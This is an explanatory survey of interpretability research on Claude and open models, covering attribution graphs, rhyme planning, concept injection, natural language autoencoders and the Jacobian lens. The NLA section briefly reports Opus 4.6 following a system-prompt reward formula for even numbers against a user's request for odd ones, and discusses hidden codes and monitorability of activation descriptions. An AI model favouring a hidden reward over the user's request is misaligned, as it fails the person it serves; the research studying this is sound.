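On 31 July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention in terms of features and add the result to attribution graphs. This is possible because of how attention decides where to look. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current token by one matrix, W_Q, and the stream at an earlier token by another, W_K. The dot product of the two results is a score, and a higher score means that the head takes more information from the earlier token. If each residual stream is roughly a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

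score ≈ Σ_s Σ_t a_s a_t (W_Q d_s) · (W_K d_t)

Here s runs over the features at the current token and t over those at the earlier one, a is a feature's activation, and d is its direction. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for instance, the last "Aunt" might have a feature for that word with activation 2, and the earlier "Sally" might have a "comes after Aunt" feature with activation 3. If the dot product for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A large contribution like this would explain why the head attended to "Sally".

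Kamath and colleagues work at Anthropic, and nobody had reproduced their method on an open model when the joint study came out the following week. OpenMOSS, an interpretability group at Fudan University, was already working on a different approach and had introduced Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) in April 2025. Lorsa does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It replaces the heads of an attention layer with many more units that are simpler, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model. The graph showed how the model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text, the same kind of step that was missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. The model was too weak for the researchers to find much else.

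OpenMOSS then applied the combination to a larger model, under the name complete replacement models. Its *Llamascopium* library dates their introduction to 12 February 2026. By April, Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs with these models for Qwen3 1.7B, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Each attention unit appears as a triangle, and selecting one shows which pairs of features did most to direct its attention. These graphs give more detail, but Lorsa only approximates attention, while an ordinary attribution graph uses the model's real attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues' method also differs from OpenMOSS's, so differences between a Claude graph and a Qwen graph could come from the method as well as the model.

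### Which open models have graphs now?

Circuit-tracer gained support for CLTs in August 2025, along with the CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. By November its authors had trained PLTs for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In April 2026 Hanna and Zheng Zhao extended the library to TopK transcoders, which Zhao and colleagues had trained at Meta. The documentation for a community-maintained copy, *circuit-tracer*, lists these sets:

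| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | Not listed |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not listed | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | Not listed |

Most of the larger models have only PLTs because CLTs need far more parameters, as the Qwen3 transcoders show. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which uses these transcoders to study how AI agents store information, reports 163,840 features per layer for every model size. For the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, the PLTs have about 67 billion parameters in total. A CLT with as many features would have more than 700 billion. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so using the same number of features for every size may leave more unexplained in the graphs for Qwen3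 14B than in those for the smallest Qwen3.

As of late 2026, Gemma 3 27B appears to be the largest open model for which outsiders can build attribution graphs with public transcoders. Its PLTs, from Gemma Scope 2, require a part of circuit-tracer that is slower, uses more memory and is still experimental. Hanna and colleagues' own paper reports tests only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 2025 version of the library also needed the whole model to fit on one GPU, and Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, before any transcoders are loaded. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes transcoders for a larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but circuit-tracer's documentation doesn't list them.

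People without their own GPU have had fewer models to choose from. Neuronpedia has offered ordinary graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and graphs with attention for Qwen3 1.7B. McDougall and colleagues wrote that Neuronpedia was adding circuit tracing for Gemma 3, but did not specify which sizes.

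## Did the circuits reported in Claude also appear in open models?

Many did, usually in a simpler form. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations reported that attribution graphs on open models had reproduced many of Anthropic's findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs mostly made sense, but they had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret. The behaviours and mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting" than Haiku's, and work on larger models was still under way.

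Some of Haiku's mechanisms can't be studied in small models because those models can't do the tasks involved. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen write in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that they couldn't study cases like the one in which Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, because Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks that complex.

### Two-hop recall

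When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph had a route through Texas features and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Gemma 2 2B, using the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features became active first, then "say Austin" features, and other paths led directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers call Gemma 2 2B relatively weak, so this kind of recall doesn't seem to require a large model.

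Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by tracing the model's own neurons instead of using transcoders. They froze the same parts of the model as in an attribution graph, along with the nonlinear part of each neuron. A neuron's contribution is then its activation multiplied by how much the output score changes per unit of that activation.

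For the Dallas question, this picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into the same six groups as in the Haiku study: "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one particular "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in their dataset.

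Arora and colleagues find the match with Haiku striking, but it is somewhat less so because they picked 23 neurons out of 257 by hand and already knew which groups Anthropic had found. Some of the labels also fit loosely. For example, the Dallas group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The steering results are better evidence, because the answers changed as one would expect from each group's label.

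### Are transcoders necessary?

If neurons are enough to find the Texas circuit, it is fair to ask what the expensive transcoders add. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features from Llama Scope on a grammar task, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survives when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value:

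faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If m is 5 for M, 4.6 for C and 1 for ∅, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9.

A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal score of 1, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. SAE circuits did about as well at a similar size. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons that produce it, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

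Tracing neurons requires no extra training, and it leaves no error nodes because the neurons produce the MLP's output exactly. But the result doesn't make transcoders redundant. The grammar task is simple, and the comparison was with SAEs, not with the cross-layer transcoders used on Haiku. Arora and colleagues also admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily. Transcoders might produce more readable circuits, which could be tested by tracing neurons on the same prompts as a baseline. Arora and colleagues think every new dictionary method should include this baseline.

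### Languages, letters and clauses

There is less evidence on whether circuits are shared across languages. Lindsey and colleagues include a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing "Le contraire de 'petit' est", the French version of the "opposite of small" question that Anthropic gave Haiku. They don't analyse the graph or compare it with graphs in other languages, so it doesn't show how much of the circuit is shared.

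There are related hints in Qwen3 and Llama. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 descriptions in Spanish, such as one of a sea animal with eight tentacles, and the model had to choose "el" or "la" before naming what was described. The features for the answer were active on the English word, even though English nouns have no grammatical gender. This resembles Haiku's lean towards English, although the Spanish experiment was one of Hanna and Ameisen's less successful ones. Arora and colleagues labelled some neurons in Llama's "capital" and "state" groups as multilingual and others as specific to English.

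Lindsey and colleagues also found features for the letters in a word, such as "begins with the letter A" or "contains the letter i". These appeared especially when spelling or sound mattered, as in acronyms and rhymes, but they often fitted the task imperfectly. For example, to find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine dedicated "-ent" features with features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The researchers could not tell whether the model really combines several rough rules or the transcoder split one rhyme feature into pieces.

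Another finding, from Llama 3.2 1B, extends the method to a question that the Haiku case studies didn't cover. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", so that the file is what the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", so that the file is the subject of the next clause. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Hanna and Mueller found features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and intervening on these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

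### Rhyme planning

Researchers have looked for rhyme planning in more open models than any other circuit reported in Haiku, and the results conflict. In Haiku, features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes the model to produce a particular word or rhyme later, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. A model could plan forward without planning backward by representing the required sound and selecting a suitable word only at the end of the line.

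In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku's first line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for SAE features that promoted a later word and whose suppression at an earlier point changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way, and removed the later word altogether, but they found none. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where they combined with features for sounds and for the compulsion in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma improvised the rhyme. However, they reached this conclusion from one couplet, and Anthropic didn't find planned words in all of Haiku's poems either.

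Hanna and Ameisen used far more couplets, with 985 first lines, and tested five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models had a readable circuit. After the model had written most of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then carried features for the required sound, such as "-ayed", from there into the second line, where they raised the scores of rhyming words.

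To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The 14B model's normal rhyming rate was about 60%. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the other words in the steered line had done little to prepare for it. The exceptions were short phrases. In some couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

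In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between its average activations on lines with each rhyme and added it at a single token. They tried this on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in all of them, though less reliably in a few of the models that were worst at rhyming. It could also change the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

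To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which set the rhyme, and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in that word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers call implicit planning universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 results, but the tests differ in what they can show. Steering the last word in an early layer is close to replacing the word the model has to rhyme with, so a model that attends to that word only when producing the rhyme would also switch to the new sound. The fill-in test is stronger evidence, but a model that ends its line wherever a rhyming word fits could also beat chance. On the other hand, Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so their interventions may have changed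 only part of the plan.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In Haiku, the line break was the only position where changing the planned word had an effect. Maar and colleagues could also steer some open models at the line break, but the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied this more closely in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest model of each family. Then they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its activation at the line break into a run on the same line with "fright" as the last word instead, and checked whether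 the next line rhymed with "fear".

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the activation at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. Patching the last word of the first line worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme there. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line throughout. The experiment had only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is a rough figure (the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%), but the rates in all the other models were much lower.

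| Study | Open models | Main result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | No planning on Haiku's carrot couplet |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Forward planning at 8B and 14B, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Signs of both in all models, line break important in two |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Line break used only in Gemma 3 27B |

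Gemma 3 27B is therefore the open model that most resembles Haiku here, but the resemblance is incomplete. Anthropic found features for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", whereas patching replaces the whole activation, so it shows that the activation contains information about the rhyme but not whether the model has already chosen a word. None of these four studies used transcoders on Gemma 3 27B, although Gemma Scope 2 provides them.

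Size alone doesn't predict which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma 3 12B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B don't.

### Planning over shorter distances

Planning is easier to find when the model has to plan only a word or so ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". Accuracy on "an" rose gradually with model size, but only the 14B model exceeded 80%.

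Its graphs contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features for saying "a" or "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero reduced the probability of "an". Raising them to five times their normal activation corrected many mistakes, including in the 4B and 8B models, so those models seem to have an early version of the same mechanism.

The planning features must affect the score of "an" mostly through later features, because the effect became much weaker when the researchers changed the planning features and froze all the others. The "accountant" direction may also raise the score of "an" by itself, but that simpler explanation doesn't account for most of the effect.

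The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they could compute the answer. Given a prompt in which four of five dogs had left, they could work out that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test by steering models at the question mark towards a different answer. The proportions of "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. A shift in proportions is easier to achieve than choosing the right article most of the time, which may be why Maar and colleagues found planning at 1 billion parameters and Hanna and Ameisen found it reliable only at 14 billion.

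Nainani and colleagues found another early example in code. They took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve. By their criteria, the model planned ahead on 13 and improvised on 11, and they could not classify the rest. In one problem, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and failed the problem.

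The base version of Gemma solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It did plan on many of these, sometimes for the wrong word. In one case it was preparing both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing the incorrect formula's feature fixed its answer. The researchers take this as evidence that instruction tuning improves planning without creating it. However, some features that passed their test promoted only one relevant word among ten, so a few of the 13 planned cases may be false positives.

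### A circuit that was already known

Most of these comparisons can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows independently how Haiku or Gemma does the task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* avoids this problem by using a circuit that researchers had already worked out by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to predict a year later than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons that raise the scores of years above the starting year and lower those below it.

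Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text. It had 49,152 features at each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, with an average of 79 active per token. Its token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. The team built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, took the 16 features with the strongest links to each of the ten likeliest answers, and calculated how each feature affected every possible year:

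effect on year t = a (d_1 + d_2 + …) · u_t

Here, a is the feature's activation, the d's are the directions it writes to its own and later layers, and u_t is the direction that raises the score of year t. They repeated this for about 100 starting years.

The CLT did find relevant features. The feature most strongly linked to "18" was active in lists of dates just before a later year, in one case a year in Roman numerals. Another did the same for prices and percentages. Goodfire points out that the CLT found these without the laborious experiments used in the original study.

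But the individual features looked different from the neurons. The 2023 neurons had adjusted to the starting year. Some of the strongest CLT features hardly did, and would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Others worked only in a narrow range, such as one that had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.

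The strangest feature was a parity feature, which promoted even years after an odd starting year. It ranked sixth among the features linked to the answer "20", though whether a year is even has no bearing on whether it is later. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case. This interpretation rests on a single feature, and for several other features, the text that activated them didn't match their calculated effects.

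The choice of prompt explains some of the narrowness. Goodfire selected features from one prompt about the year 11, so features specialised for years near 11 were bound to appear. The 2023 study combined many prompts, and Goodfire thinks that doing the same with CLT features might remove some of the distracting ones and leave a cleaner circuit.

### Addition: a helix or a lookup table?

Addition shows the same difference between narrow features and a general rule, and researchers disagree about the mechanism. In Haiku, the last digit of 36 + 59 came from a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This works like an entry in a lookup table. But Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs of the same task contain lookup-table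 features and don't seem to recover the helix.

A helix looks like a circle when seen from one end. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around that circle, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. The standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum do this for any pair of digits, so a model wouldn't need a separate entry for each pair. Position along the helix can represent the overall size of the number, which a circle loses.

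A dictionary trained for sparsity can hide this structure. In the clock example, every activation is a point on a circle, such as (−0.31, 0.95) for the digit 3. Four features, pointing left, right, up and down, could reconstruct all ten digits perfectly, but most digits would need two of them at once. Ten features, one for each digit, would do the same with only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the ten.

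Each digit has its own feature in the resulting code, so the code no longer shows that 3 is closer to 4 than to 8. The circle still exists in the directions of the ten features, but an attribution graph shows them as separate nodes. Lindsey and colleagues describe transcoders as "shattering" the geometry because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape.

So the two accounts may be compatible. An attribution graph traces one calculation, such as 57 + 39, while the evidence for a general method of addition comes from comparing many calculations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from several prompts, or training replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

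Until someone does this, the lookup features in Haiku are ambiguous. Anthropic showed that swapping one for another changes the answer roughly as expected, but this would also happen if each feature were a fragment of a circle. Researchers can look for the circle in an open model by recording its activations across many sums, but only Anthropic can do this for Haiku.

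## Did methods that put activations into words carry over from Claude to open models?

Researchers have to work out what each direction means when they use features and attribution graphs. Since 2025 Anthropic has tried three more direct ways of putting activations into words: asking the model what is in its activations, training a second model to describe them, and calculating which words they make the model more likely to produce. All three methods now run on open models, but the tests often differ from those used on Claude.

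### Asking the model

A model's description of its own activations might be made up. To check it, researchers need to know what the activations contain, so they insert a concept themselves. Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. His experiments, first published in 2025, covered nine Claude models.

Lindsey made a vector for each concept by comparing activations. For "all caps", he subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. He then told the model that someone might have injected a thought into its activations, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything. In control trials he added no vector.

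With the "all caps" vector injected, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything related to the concept. The timing matters because a steered model could otherwise infer the injection by noticing that it keeps writing about shouting. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and other Claude models did so less often. The production models almost never reported an injection in control trials, while base models often did.

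Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A low detection rate can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to answer rather than unable. Lindsey warns that researchers can check only the detection and the concept's name. Anything else a model adds, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be invented.

### Concept injection on open models

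*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the test on a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Both models detected a substantial share of the injections. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials and Llama gave none in 50, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apples" was a common wrong answer.

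*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the most detailed figures, which are for Gemma 3 27B. Over 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, Gemma detected the injection 38.2% of the time on average. When it detected one, its rate of naming the concept correctly ranged from 47% for concepts it rarely detected to 66% for those it nearly always detected. Multiplying the average detection rate by these naming rates gives a rate of roughly 18 to 25% for both detecting and naming the concept, close to the 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

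The match could easily be a coincidence, because a different list of concepts could have produced a much higher or lower average. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It often detected concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic and scorpions, but never detected irony, karma or pillows.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers added the vector only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation and removed it before the model answered. They still found signs of detection, including in two larger models. They also cite a study in which ablating refusal directions raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This fits Lindsey's observation that training a model to refuse can hide the ability.

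Fine-tuning can raise the rate further. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained a version of Qwen2.5 32B to notice steering, and it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But that training may have created a new mechanism, so the result gives little evidence about whether ordinary Qwen has the ability.

Essentially the same test reproduced Claude's basic result in the open models, but what the result means is less clear. Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on text the model has already written. He also requires the model to represent that it is in that state, which he did not test directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the possibility that models merely react to something irregular in their processing and report it. The frequent wrong guesses in Qwen and Llama would fit that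 explanation.

### Training a second model to describe activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses to answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

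The verbalizer's prompt contains a special token. The researchers replace that token's fixed starting vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned map then turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the map is needed because the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description inside a fixed prompt, so it differs from the activation the original model had while reading the original text.

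The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction:

loss = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E means the average over many activations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

The vector h̄ is the average activation. If the loss is 0.15 and the average squared distance of activations from h̄ is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

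Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because an untrained verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize text snippets, focusing on what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to predict activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

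The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately, and the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. By the end, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting behaviour also helps keep the text readable. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

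### What NLAs found in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, including whether a description revealed facts about the user that the text implied. Scores improved during training on all three models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

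The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best score on four of the five tasks. The researchers caution against comparing the models, which had different training budgets. Even so, a higher FVE evidently doesn't guarantee more informative descriptions across different models.

The researchers also returned to the carrot couplet that Anthropic had used to study rhyme planning in Haiku 3.5. At the line break, the NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited a description to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two results. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, but steering succeeded only about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that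 of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely. The researchers tried to avoid this problem in another experiment. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not add a request for them. But the original preference for even numbers was fragile and did not seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

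The main weakness of NLAs is that they confabulate, or make things up. The Opus 4.6 NLA wrongly described a text about Korean history as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows another description that quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the text. False claims remained about equally common throughout training.

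Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for repeated themes. But these checks work only for claims about the input. If an NLA's description includes the claim that the model suspects a trick, there is no known right answer to compare it with.

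### The open NLAs

Anthropic released its training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists two that are available to use on Neuronpedia, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Both layers are about two-thirds of the way through their models, as in the Claude experiments. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes another released NLA, for layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B.

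For Gemma, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is within the range for Claude, so the method runs on an open model, but it doesn't show that Gemma's descriptions are as good as Claude's. Chat made up half of the reinforcement learning data for the open NLAs, whereas the Claude NLAs used about 95% ordinary text. The results on the five tasks are also for Claude only, and the Opus 4.6 result shows that the FVE can be a poor guide to performance on them.

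Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers ready-made examples for both hosted models, such as planning in poetry and a two-step question about an animal. Visitors can judge whether a description looks plausible, but the examples don't include a success rate to compare with the 50% for steering Opus.

People outside Anthropic have trained NLAs too. Andy Xu made one for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce the poetry planning result. The failure might come from the NLA, or the model may not plan its rhymes. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses Anthropic's recipe to train an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3 8B and adds a new kind of test. One example tests whether the NLA can recover a writer's native language from Qwen's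 activations on an essay they wrote in English.

The open releases also let researchers test how much the descriptions depend on the model they describe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor was given descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The descriptions were still usable, but the swap lost the equivalent of about 20 to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised Gemma's FVE by 0.33, so a loss of this size would be between 0.07 and 0.20.

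Anurin concludes that the open NLAs mostly summarise the text the model has read. A summary would help any reconstructor, whereas a description of how one model processes the text should help other models' reconstructors much less. The descriptions also rely heavily on invented quotations. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same exchange on the Claude NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tasks.

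There is better evidence that NLAs transfer between versions of the same model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models described the copies' activations and named the word at 14 to 27% of token positions. They couldn't have copied the word from the text, though they may have guessed it from the hints. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between versions of Claude, but did not study it carefully.

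### The Jacobian lens

The third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs no second language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how a small change to an activation would change the model's output, averaged over many texts. The lens is named after the Jacobian matrix, which records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly.

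For layer ℓ, the matrix is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The vector h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers token positions and 1,000 prompts. On any single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both what an activation usually leads the model to produce and how the model happens to use it there, and averaging keeps mainly the first.

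To read an activation, the researchers skip the remaining layers and use the matrix in their place:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the vector, W_U is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the later layers, on average, double the first number and then swap the two. The activation (2, 1) becomes (1, 4). If the scoring directions are (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider", and we leave out the rescaling, "web" scores 1 and "spider" scores 4, so the lens's top word is "spider". An older method, the logit lens, applies the scoring matrix directly to (2, 1), so its top word is "web". The logit lens works well near the end of a model, where few layers remain, but less well earlier.

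In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". At intermediate layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "6".

### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations found by the J-lens act as a shared workspace, which many parts of the model can read from and write to. They take the idea from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it widely. They do not claim to address subjective experience. The invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026)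 discuss what the parallel might imply about consciousness.

If there is a workspace, the same representation should serve many tasks. The researchers swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

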